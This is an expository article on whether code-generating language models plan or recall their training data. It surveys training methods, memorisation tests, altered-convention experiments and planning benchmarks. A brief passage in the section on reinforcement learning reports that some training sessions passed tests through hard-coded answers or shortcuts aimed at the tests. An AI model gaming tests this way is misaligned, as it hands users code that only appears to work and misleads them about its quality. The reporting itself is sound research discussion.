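# Whether code-generating language models plan or reproduce patterns from their training data

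## What the question means and how code models are made

A code model is a language model that people use to write programs. Those that came into wide use in 2021 mostly completed a line or a short function. By 2026, a user could type "add a login page to my app" and get back edited files, a set of tests and a page that works. People who build and use these systems disagree about how the models turn a request into code. Some think the model reassembles programs from its training data, while others think training has given it a general ability to work towards a goal.

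The login request leaves nearly everything open. It doesn't specify whether people sign in with an email address, a username or a Google account, whether the app already has a table of users, or who creates the accounts if it doesn't. The database should store only a hash of each password (a scrambled form from which nobody can easily recover the original), so someone has to choose a hashing method. Someone also has to decide how long a login lasts, what happens after ten wrong guesses, how users reset forgotten passwords, and which existing pages should now require a login. Even the error message involves a choice, because an attacker can learn from "no such account" which addresses are registered. A request like this is underspecified, meaning that several different programs would satisfy it but the user wants only some of them. Each open choice multiplies the number of programs that would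 satisfy the request.

A human programmer settles some of these points by convention, some by reading the existing code and some by asking. The blogger ezyang (2026) describes how a senior engineer given a broad assignment reviews code, reads documents, talks to people and does small starter tasks before building anything. A helpful assistant's first obligation, by contrast, is to follow the instruction. If a code model fills every gap sensibly without asking questions, the finished page alone does not show whether the model worked out what this app needs or reproduced the login page most common in public code, which would suit most apps well enough.

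### From text to working code

Developers begin with pretraining. They collect a very large body of text, including source code from public repositories, and cut it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable values. It takes in a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the values so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity to minimise is

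−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

summed over every position t. After many lines of Python that test whether a number is even, the model will give a high probability to "2" following "n %". To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

That formula favours neither copying nor understanding. Storing a popular file word for word lowers the sum, and so does learning a rule that helps predict a thousand different files. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) makes the general point that an objective that rewards fitting the training data does not by itself determine what a model does with data it has never seen. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist2point0 argues that models can be expected to learn many rules, because if no document occurs twice, every adjustment comes from text the model has not seen before, and pretraining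 constantly rewards prediction on new material. The writer is unsure how strong this argument is, and its premise is doubtful for code because programmers copy popular files from project to project.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it might follow the login request with the next item on a to-do list. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, changes this by training the model further on requests paired with good answers. Developers commonly add training on human judgements of which answer is better. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) dates both steps to around 2022. He says that they and pretraining were the stable recipe until 2025, when laboratories added another major stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

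For code, that stage is largely reinforcement learning on tests. The model writes several attempts at a programming task, a computer runs each one against automatic tests, and training makes the choices in the passing attempts more probable. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) explains that "verifiable" means a deterministic procedure can label an answer right or wrong, and that mathematics and code are the typical cases. The advantage over fine-tuning on expert examples, according to *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), is that nobody has to supply a worked solution. The model now learns from its own successful attempts as well as from what humans wrote. This matters for the dispute because a solution can be missing from every public repository and still be close to something in training.

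Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that models trained this way develop strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. According to nostalgebraist2point0, the pretrained model may already have a latent ability, "in some philosophical sense", to plan at length and carry out the plan, but other methods rarely bring it out reliably.

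The reward covers only what the tests check. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that rewards on outcomes guide the model towards "syntactically correct and test-passing programs", but a program can pass its tests and still be bad. If the login tests check only that the right password opens the page and a wrong one does not, a page that stores every password in plain text passes. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that some successful sessions in the model's training data relied on hard-coded answers or on shortcuts aimed at the tests, while some failed sessions contained useful searching and repair.

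Finally, a loop turns a code model into a coding agent. Willison (2026) defines coding agents as systems in which a language model writes code that tools then compile, run or test "in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's message. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list files. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends, possibly after hundreds of calls, when the model outputs a message, which may be a question to the user.

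For the login page, an agent might list the files, search for an existing user table, write the new page, run the tests, read an error and correct the page. Ordinary source code shows little of this process because it consists mostly of finished files. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) therefore argues for training models on recorded cycles of action and result before the usual fine-tuning on example sessions and the reinforcement learning that follows. The KAT-Coder developers treat the harness as part of the training distribution and vary it so that the model does not depend on one set of tools.

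A coding agent's training distribution is the range of texts and tasks it was trained on, including tools and ways of working, weighted by how often each kind occurs. A task can fall outside this distribution in one respect but not others, for example by using a programming language rarely or never seen in training, or by being far longer than anything in training. An agent can also start with a wrong guess, read the error message and correct its code, so a working result does not show that the model had the solution at the start, whether from memory or from a plan.

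### Three meanings of planning

People who say that a code model plans may have any of three things in mind.

The most visible kind of plan is a list of steps that the model writes before or during its work. Codex has a built-in tool for keeping such a list up to date. Reading the list does not show whether the model uses it to write the code. Engineers often start a task by listing steps, and a model could reproduce that habit and then write the same code it would have written without the list.

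*Where's the Plan?* (2026) contrasts written reasoning steps, which can be inspected, with latent planning, which takes place entirely in a model's hidden activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning as an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model to produce that word or concept and also shapes the text leading up to it. Suppose a model writes a login program that loads a password-hashing library on its first line and uses it sixty lines later. The model may have written the first line because it already represented the later hashing step, which would be planning. It could also have written that line because login programs in its training data usually open with it, then added the hashing step because the library was already there, which doesn't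 require planning. Both processes could produce the same program, so Hanna and Ameisen ask for causal evidence from inside the network.

In its third meaning, planning is a pattern of behaviour in which an agent reaches a goal even when circumstances change. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, test an agent that has to cross a grid with walls. They reflect the grid, rotate it by 90 degrees, transpose it, or swap the start and the goal. Each change preserves the size of the grid, the density of walls and the length of the shortest route, so the difficulty of the route would not explain why an agent coped with one version and failed on another. A comparable test for the login page would rename the user table, move the settings file or swap one library for an equivalent, and then check whether the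 agent still delivers a working login. Failure would not necessarily mean that the agent lacked a goal because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent may also fail consistently for lack of ability.

Research on goals in AI systems is divided in a similar way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes behavioural studies, which infer goals from what a system does, from mechanistic ones, which look for them in its internal states. Evidence from one kind of study does not automatically support conclusions of the other kind. For example, an agent can reach its goal through trial and error, helped by error messages, with hardly any latent planning, while a model that prepares a word several tokens ahead can still be very bad at organising a week of work.

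### Four grades of dependence on training data

"It was in the training data" is just as elastic. The narrowest reading is verbatim copying, in which the model outputs a stored text word for word or nearly so. Software engineers already have a scale for looser resemblance, from research on duplicated code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, take it from a 2007 taxonomy by Roy and Cordy:

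- Type I copies differ only in spacing and comments.
- Type II copies have renamed variables or functions.
- Type III copies have modified statements.
- Type IV copies do the same thing in different syntax.

A search for matching text finds the top of this list easily and can miss the bottom altogether.

Such a search misses what Meeus and colleagues call functional memorisation, in which a model writes differently worded code that does the same thing as a program in its training data. Like verbatim copying, this is a form of recall. Under their definition, the generated function must behave like the original when both run on the same inputs, its text must differ substantially from the original, and a comparison model, as similar as possible but never exposed to that function, must fail to produce an equivalent. The comparison matters most, because a model can produce equivalent code without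 having memorised it. Any competent programmer asked to check a password will hash the input and compare it with the stored hash, so a match there is no sign of memorisation. But suppose a company's code locks an account for 37 minutes after the fourth wrong guess, and the prompt mentions neither number. If the exposed model reproduces the rule and the comparison model does not, memorisation is by far the best explanation.

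In recombination, the model joins parts from its training data into a whole that did not appear there. The login form may resemble one in a tutorial, and the limit on wrong guesses may resemble one in another project, with both translated into the app's language. Research has been moving towards this looser view of memorisation. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work in which models assemble memories from partly overlapping sequences as well as exact duplicates.

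A model depends on its training data most loosely when it applies a learned procedure to new input. For example, a model that can trace who has permission to see what in an unfamiliar codebase learned how to do this from its training data. But it could not have memorized the answer for that codebase, because the data did not contain it.

The line between recombining fragments and applying a general procedure is blurry. To join two fragments of code, a model must match their variable names, data types and order of execution. A model that does this reliably for fragments it has never seen together has learned a fairly general procedure. One participant in the online debate *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* argues that there is no hard boundary. On this view, any system other than a literal lookup table extends what it has learned to new situations, and even changing the tense of a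 memorised sentence is a very small invention.

Planning and reproducing learned patterns can overlap. A model might have learned from thousands of project histories that the user table comes before the login page, and order its work accordingly, which would be both a learned pattern and planning. Hanna and Ameisen looked for latent planning in tasks that had probably appeared in pretraining, reasoning that models' abilities are often stronger there. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that memorising may even be a prerequisite for generalising well. A model's output can therefore show both planning and dependence on training, and evidence of one does not refute the other. The two accounts differ over what happens when the familiar patterns no longer fit.

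### What each account predicts

One of four accounts of how code models succeed is *recall*, in which success comes mainly from stored solutions. Djiré and colleagues hypothesise that performance on memorised material falls abruptly after a slight change to the input, while performance based on a learned rule declines gradually as the changes grow. They caution that a steep fall can also mean the model never learned enough about that kind of problem.

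Jeremy Howard, who teaches the fast.ai course on machine learning, stated the *recombination* account in a March 2026 interview excerpted in *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*. He regards coding as a kind of translation, in which the model finds the parts of its training data that together solve the problem and writes them in the required language. He says that when he asks for a design that has not been done many times before, he gets one that resembles it only on the surface, which can be disastrous if the aim was to avoid the familiar design. He sees no point in continuing a conversation once it has moved beyond what the training data covers.

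According to the *general ability* account, training produces skills that carry over to unfamiliar tasks, so models should fail more often as tasks get harder. Its supporters point out that even early models could handle requests for "an X that is also a Y" when the two had almost certainly never appeared together. This alone does not distinguish their account from Howard's, because combining an X with a Y is recombination. They also need evidence that models succeed on tasks where a necessary part is new.

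A reply to Howard in the same debate gives the *missing context* account, which holds that models most often fail because they lack information about the situation and what the user needs. On this view, some apparently stupid answers are correct solutions to the wrong task.

| Account | Success as tasks move away from the training data, difficulty held fixed | Which way errors lean | Does more information repair them? |
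|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Falls sharply once the task no longer matches a stored one | Towards the stored solution, even where the task has changed | Rarely, unless it contains the answer or triggers the right memory |
| Recombination | Holds while the parts are familiar, then falls where a needed part is missing | Towards common designs that look similar | Only if it supplies the missing part |
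| General ability | Changes little, or declines gradually | No strong lean towards familiar programs; errors follow difficulty | Yes, where the task depends on facts the model lacks |
| Missing context | Changes little if the prompt describes the situation fully | Towards what a typical user would have wanted | Yes, in most cases |

The predictions about distance hold difficulty fixed because unfamiliar tasks are usually harder too. A model may do worse in an obscure programming language because it lacks examples or because the language is awkward for everyone. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) explains that telling memorisation from generalisation requires tasks that differ in how much relevant material the training data holds. Unless those tasks are equally hard, a drop in success may reflect difficulty alone. Critics who favour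 the recombination account also have to name the missing part in advance. Otherwise they can explain any failure afterwards by declaring the task out of distribution.

The direction of a model's errors can help show where they come from. Willison (2026) describes a recurring concern that models will steer programmers towards the tools best represented in their training data, though the title of his post, "Perhaps not Boring Technology after all", suggests doubt about it. Reinforcement learning on tests also biases models towards code that passes the tests but neglects qualities the tests don't measure, such as maintainability. None of the four accounts predicts this bias by itself.

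Recombination and missing context are easy to confuse because both predict an ordinary email-and-password page for an unusual app. They predict different results once the user explains the app. Suppose it runs on shared terminals in a hospital ward, where nurses sign in by tapping a badge and must be able to hand over within seconds. If the model only lacked context, its design should change to fit. If it can only combine familiar parts, and its training data contained nothing close to badge handovers, it should return to the usual page or simply add a badge reader to it. This test works only if the user describes the ward without giving a worked example of a badge login, because the example would supply the missing part and both accounts would then predict success.

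## 2021 to 2024: first tests of recall against reasoning

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, which they made by training GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub already held more than ten public collections of solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, so a model tested on existing problems could recall solutions from its training data. To avoid this, the researchers wrote 164 problems by hand and named the set HumanEval. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a docstring, which describes what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and automatic tests check it.

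With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, while GPT-3, a general language model, solved none. With 100 attempts it solved 70.2%. To estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, Chen and colleagues drew n samples, counted the c correct ones and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The gap between the two scores means that on many problems a correct program was among the model's guesses without being its usual guess.

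In another test, which bears more directly on the dispute, they wrote longer and longer docstrings by chaining operations from a set of 13 simple ones on strings, such as converting a string to lowercase or removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, so going from one operation to five would cut it by a factor of 16 to 81. They remark that a human programmer who can manage a chain of two should manage a chain of any length. Codex also made mistakes in matching operations to variables. When asked to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers, it computed y + 3 and x − 4, then returned z times the unchanged w.

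This was poor evidence for general ability, but it doesn't fit a simple recombination account very well either, because every part was familiar and only the length of the chain was unusual. One would expect a steady fall from any process with a fixed chance of error at each step. The fault may not lie in the programming. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021), a sceptical paper, raises the possibility that a model fails to extract the right specification from the English.

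HumanEval soon became easy even for OpenAI's smaller models. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, measured scores of 87.2% for gpt-4o-mini and 89.6% for gpt-4.1-nano. The problems had been public for years by then, so those scores may partly reflect recall.

### Searching for copied solutions

Chen and colleagues cited a count in which fewer than 0.1% of Codex's outputs matched code from its training data, and those matches were common, recurring expressions. The count is weak evidence about anything other than verbatim copying. In *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar and D'Ambros (2022) gave Codex 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a popular practice site. Codex solved 96% of them without worked examples, and they found clear signs of memorised code. Codex's much lower score on HumanEval, 28.8%, also suggests that it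 relied on recall for the HackerRank problems, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) doubted that HumanEval was really unseen, because a model can copy the solution to a task like sorting a list or checking for a prime number. They instead used programming contest problems, which are new and leave the competitor to find the algorithm, and split their data by date so that all the training material was older than the test problems. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem, discarded the more than 99% that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. It solved 34.2% of the held-out problems and ranked on average in the top 54.3% in ten simulated Codeforces contests. Because AlphaCode generated so many programs,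 a good part of this success was due to the filtering.

Li and colleagues checked AlphaCode for copying by finding the longest stretch of text that each of 50 correct C++ and 50 correct Python solutions shared with the training data. They did the same for human solutions. The model's solutions and the human ones overlapped with the training data to a similar extent, but less than 1% of the model's solutions shared more than 600 characters with the contest data, against about 3% of the human ones. Most of the shared text was boilerplate for reading input. They then split 50 of the model's solutions into the pieces that matched training programs and found no copied core logic.

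Li and colleagues also rewrote problem descriptions. When the description asked for the opposite of the original problem, the share of correct samples fell from 17.1% to 0.1%, while a wordier description of the same problem gave 19.4%. They concluded that the model used the description rather than just trying every program of the right general kind.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022), an outside check, found somewhat more resemblance between AlphaCode's programs and human ones, with four exact matches, all on easier problems. Easy problems often have one obvious short solution, so these matches are weak evidence of memorisation. But this kind of search would miss functional memorisation.

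Later evidence suggests that models recognise familiar problems from very little information. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports an experiment that deleted 90% of the words in programming problems. All six models, including three trained for reasoning, kept a median pass rate above 85% as long as the function's descriptive name remained. With the name masked, the median fell to 65%. A good name briefly describes the task, which may explain part of the higher pass rate. It can't explain the 65% rate, and a tenth of a problem statement is seldom enough to work out the problem.

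### Keeping the task and changing a convention

Searching for copies requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private. In 2023 two groups tried an approach that needs only the model. They took a task that models do well, changed one of its conventions, and kept the difficulty as close to the original as possible.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conventions in force. An ordinary test gives the model a new x under the usual w. An altered-task test changes w, and it runs as follows:

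1. Choose a task and a convention that nearly all examples of it share, such as counting in base ten.
2. Replace the convention with another that calls for the same reasoning but gives different answers.
3. State the new convention in the prompt.
4. Ask some very easy questions to check that the model has understood it.
5. Compare scores under the old and new conventions.

Changing the usual convention should lower a model's score if its procedure works only under that convention, and leave the score about the same if the procedure is general.

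For programming, Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. In Python, "qrstu"[4] is "u"; in ThonPy it is "t". They asked models to predict the output of programs and to write programs for HumanEval problems. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, did much worse in ThonPy:

| GPT-4's task | Python | ThonPy |
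|---|---|---|
| Easy check questions, reasoning step by step | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Predicting a program's output, reasoning step by step | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Writing a program, one attempt | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Writing a program, ten attempts | 93.3% | 64.9% |

The last two rows cover only the 53 problems where the original program would fail its tests in ThonPy because of the numbering. Across all 164 problems, the single-attempt score fell less, from 87.4% to 68.2%, since many programs work the same in both languages. GPT-4's answers to the check questions suggest that its drop did not come from misunderstanding the instruction. Misunderstanding could still explain GPT-3.5's drop, because the model answered only 25.9% of the check questions correctly under the new rule.

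Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on 11 tasks, including arithmetic, chess and music, and found that performance dropped on all of them. In two-digit addition, GPT-4 scored 98.2% in base 10, 74.0% in base 16, 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. It did worst in base 9 even though that base is the closest to base 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16 far more often, so the score depended on how common the base was, which points to memory. With 16 worked additions in the prompt, however, GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9.

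The method's weak point is that it requires the ordinary and altered versions of a task to be equally difficult. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist, and that base 11 is arguably harder because it has an extra digit. People might also do worse under an unfamiliar convention if they had to answer quickly. The method can also overstate a model's ability to reason. MATLAB and R already number from one, so a model that succeeds at ThonPy may be combining Python with a convention from another language. Wu and colleagues place reasoning and recitation on a continuum rather than concluding that GPT-4 only recites, because models usually scored above chance on the altered tasks, and those that were better at the ordinary version were mostly better at the altered one.

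Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, altered Python in a way that is legal in the language itself. Python lets a programmer reassign the names of its built-in functions. Normally len counts the items in a list and print displays a value. Their example swaps the two, as this small program does:

```python
print, len = len, print

def show_count(x):
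    "Display how many items x holds"
    len(print(x))
```

Python evaluates the right-hand side of the first line before assigning anything, so afterwards len refers to the function that displays and print to the function that counts. If x is the list [7, 8, 9], the inner call, print(x), returns 3, and the outer call, len(3), displays it, as the docstring specifies. The usual code, print(len(x)), now fails because len(x) displays the whole list and returns None, Python's empty value, and print(None) then gives an error when it tries to count the items in None.

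Miceli-Barone and colleagues built 1,000 such cases from functions in public repositories. Each case had a swap statement, the start of the function and two possible bodies: the original, which the swap had made wrong, and a corrected version with the two names exchanged. Every model they tested assigned a higher probability to the wrong body in every case. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, the margin was wider for larger models.

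Pretrained models predict what people usually write, and people hardly ever write len(print(x)), so these models might favor the familiar program even if they could identify the correct one. Chat models did not report probabilities, so the researchers showed them both versions and asked for the correct one. OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, chose correctly less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's 10 to 18%, whereas guessing would have given about 50%. This is stronger evidence for learned patterns than the drops in ThonPy, because difficulty alone would push a model towards chance, and these models scored far below chance by choosing the familiar program.

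Miceli Barone and colleagues repeated the choice test in their 2025 paper, and the earlier result held for ordinary models but not for models trained to reason. Gpt-4o-mini scored 1.65%, and only 1.90% when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test set. R1's size may have helped, and so may contamination, since the cases had been public since 2023. Still, R1's score counts against the 2023 paper's conclusion that language models are unsuitable for tasks that deviate statistically from their training data.

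Models continued to do poorly on harder versions of the test. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models the complete rules of a small C-like language and asked them to run programs by those rules. One variant swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that 5 + 2 gives 3. Another replaced the operators with letters from the rare Caucasian-Albanian script. Accuracy on the final result reached 90% under normal rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points as the rules became stranger and the programs more complex. When models had to list every step of a long run, the best scored 35%. Part of the drop in accuracy must come from complexity alone, because the machine-generated programs had a median length of 794 lines, compared with 19 for the human-written ones.

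### Problems newer than the model

Another way to rule out recall is to test a model on problems published after its training cutoff, the date on which its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced a test that collects contest problems from May 2023 onwards and labels each with its release date. A sudden drop in a model's scores at its cutoff suggests that its scores on earlier problems included recall.

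Two models showed such a drop. The 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's code model did much worse on problems released after August 2023, just before the model's release, and GPT-4o did worse on problems released after its November 2023 cutoff. The drops appeared mainly on problems from LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions, while scores on problems from other sites stayed fairly smooth from month to month. That pattern suggests contamination from one heavily copied source. It also means that much of these models' success did not depend on having seen the solutions.

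Comparing scores before and after a cutoff has a flaw, which *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) examines using LiveCodeBench's own results. Later contests are harder, so even a model with no contamination would score lower on them. The remedy is to compare with control models whose cutoffs come after the newest problem. Whatever drop the controls show must come from the problems themselves, which leaves

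effect of recall ≈ (drop for the tested model) − (drop for the controls).

If a model's score falls by 15 points at its training cutoff and the controls fall by 10, recall could explain only the remaining 5 points. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, this kind of analysis estimated an excess drop of 5.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The excess drop was larger at two dates in spring 2024 than at the model's actual cutoff in July, so the paper does not claim to have detected a leak at the cutoff. Solutions to a contest may spread across the web for months, so the cutoff does not cleanly separate problems whose solutions were in the training data from those whose solutions were not. Researchers later had to ask the same questions about SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs.

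A new problem can still be of a familiar kind. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) studied programming by example, where the kind of problem matters more than its date. The user gives only inputs and outputs, and the model has to find the program. From "Ada Lovelace → A.L." and "Alan Turing → A.T.", for instance, it should infer a rule that extracts initials. Li and Ellis used lists, strings and an uncommon graphics language that typical training data covers poorly. Pretrained models did badly, but they did much better after fine-tuning on this type of task, provided that the test problems resembled those used in fine-tuning.

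One would expect this if the models had learned a procedure with a limited range. They solved problems they had not seen, so recall alone cannot explain their success, but the skill did not carry over freely to different kinds of problems. Reinforcement learning on tests has since given models practice on far more kinds of tasks, which makes it harder to find a kind outside their training distribution.

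### The argument that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a broader argument against general ability in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), where he describes what the models do as "universal approximate retrieval". He grants that they know a lot about planning, such as which actions exist and what usually comes first. But he argues that a list of sensible actions may not work as a plan, because actions taken for one goal can interfere with another. He says that some papers claiming language models can plan used tasks where such interference hardly matters, and that in others a person did the difficult part for the model by prompting it until it had corrected the plan.

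Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, shows how the parts of a goal can interfere with each other. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a version in which a hand can pick up, put down, stack and unstack lettered blocks. It holds one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each half of the goal is easy alone, but the order matters. A planner that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B. B is now covered and can't go onto C, so the planner has to take A off again. The right order is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B.

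In 2022 Kambhampati's group built PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. Its best-known variant, Mystery Blocksworld, also uses the altered-task method. It keeps the rules but disguises the names, so "stack" might become an unrelated verb. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes the purpose as testing whether models rely on common-sense knowledge to make plans, and how much disguising that knowledge hurts their performance. A conventional planning program uses only the formal rules, so the new names don't affect it.

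Kambhampati still considered the models useful. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes letting a model suggest plans while a separate program with a correct description of the problem checks them. A coding agent that runs tests and revises its code works in a similar way, but tests are a far less complete check. Such an agent's success would not refute Kambhampati's claim, which is about what the model can do alone.

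In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) wrote that progress on PlanBench had been surprisingly slow until then. They called o1's performance "a quantum improvement", though still far from a perfect score. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up from the next month, describes earlier language models as roughly "approximate retrievers" and says o1 seems to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner". It also objects to o1's cost, arguing that a cheaper model with an external checker can sometimes do about as well and guarantee valid plans.

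PlanBench has since become easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, with no outside planner. For a harder test, described in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. PlanBench's commonly used Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks, while theirs have up to 477. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings and ran the test again. The table gives the number of problems solved.

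| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a leading conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

On these figures, the claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds, at least when any valid plan is acceptable. GPT-5 produced one correct plan of 1,729 steps, which a model that made errors as often as Codex did on chained docstrings would almost certainly not have finished. Conventional planners are still much better at the harder problem of finding the shortest plan, and they use a tiny fraction of the computing power.

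Kambhampati's explanation fits the older models better. GPT-4.1 solved nothing once the names were disguised, as would be expected if it were retrieving familiar text, and GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost under 6%, but its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, so memory of similar problems may have helped it there. However, it lost seven solutions in both groups of domains, falling from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. If recognition were the main reason for its success, it should have lost many more in the domains it didn't recognise.

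A model can plan well using a method it learned in training. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal arrangement, a well-known strategy that takes extra moves but avoids most of the interference. Gemini probably learned this strategy from its training data, but it still had to apply it correctly to hundreds of blocks in a new arrangement.

### Program states inside a model

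All of these tests rely on a model's answers as evidence of how it produced them. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked at the activations instead. They trained a language model on artificial programs for moving around a two-dimensional grid. The training text gave a few examples of the grid's starting and ending states before each program, but never the states in between. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to read those intermediate states from the model's activations. The probe became more accurate as the model's training went on, even though the model was trained only to predict the next token. Tracking the grid would have no obvious use in a model that had learned only which commands tend to follow which.

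The usual objection to such results is that a probe might learn to carry out the commands itself, since the activations contain information about the commands the model has read. To control for this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean, as if "turn left" now meant "turn right". They left the model's activations as they were and trained a new probe to find the states that would follow under the changed meanings. A probe that did all the interpreting should learn either set of meanings about equally well, so if it does better with the original meanings, the activations must already reflect them.

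The control addresses that objection, but others remain. A model trained only on short programs in a tiny artificial language may learn things that a model trained on all of GitHub does not. A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it when it writes the next command. Finally, tracking what a program has done so far is different from planning what to write next, so the result is not evidence of latent planning.

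## March 2025 to July 2026: looking for plans inside the model

Jin and Rinard used probes to look for the state that a program had already reached. A latent plan is harder to look for because it concerns code that the model has not written yet. It is also not obvious why a model would have one, since pretraining only trains it to predict the next token.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates that token's activations. The model can also use the activations it computed for earlier tokens, but not later ones, through a mechanism called attention. Something it computes while processing line 3 of a program can therefore help it write line 60.

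### Preparing for later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), a different group from the one that invented ThonPy, offer two explanations for how this comes about. In pre-caching, the model computes something for use on later tokens even though it doesn't help with the next one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too.

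Suppose a model has just written "for user in". To continue, it must compute that a list comes next. This information is a breadcrumb because it is needed now and will be useful again inside the loop. If the model also computed at this point what the function should return after the loop, it would be pre-caching.

Ordinary training can produce both. The error at any token depends partly on what the model computed at earlier tokens, so training adjusts the computation at token i to reduce the errors there and at every later token. The adjustment is proportional to

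−Σ ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i, summed over all j ≥ i,

where ℓ_j is the error of the prediction made at token j, and θ_i stands for the model's adjustable values as it uses them at token i. The terms with j greater than i reward preparation. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without those terms. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never rewards it for leaving anything there for later use. The amount by which it falls short of an ordinary model is a measure of pre-caching.

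The first experiment used an invented task in which preparation helps. The model receives random numbers one at a time. Depending on a random signal, it must either repeat the current number or add up sin(10x) for the ten numbers x that came before. The efficient method is to pre-cache, which means computing each sine when its number arrives and adding up the stored results when the sum is required. The experiment showed that transformers can learn to do this. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary transformer had an error of 0.003. The myopic one had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

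On ordinary English the difference was much smaller. A small GPT-2 model reached an average error per token of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that could not look back at earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of looking back, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, but the largest model Wu and colleagues tested had only 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable values).

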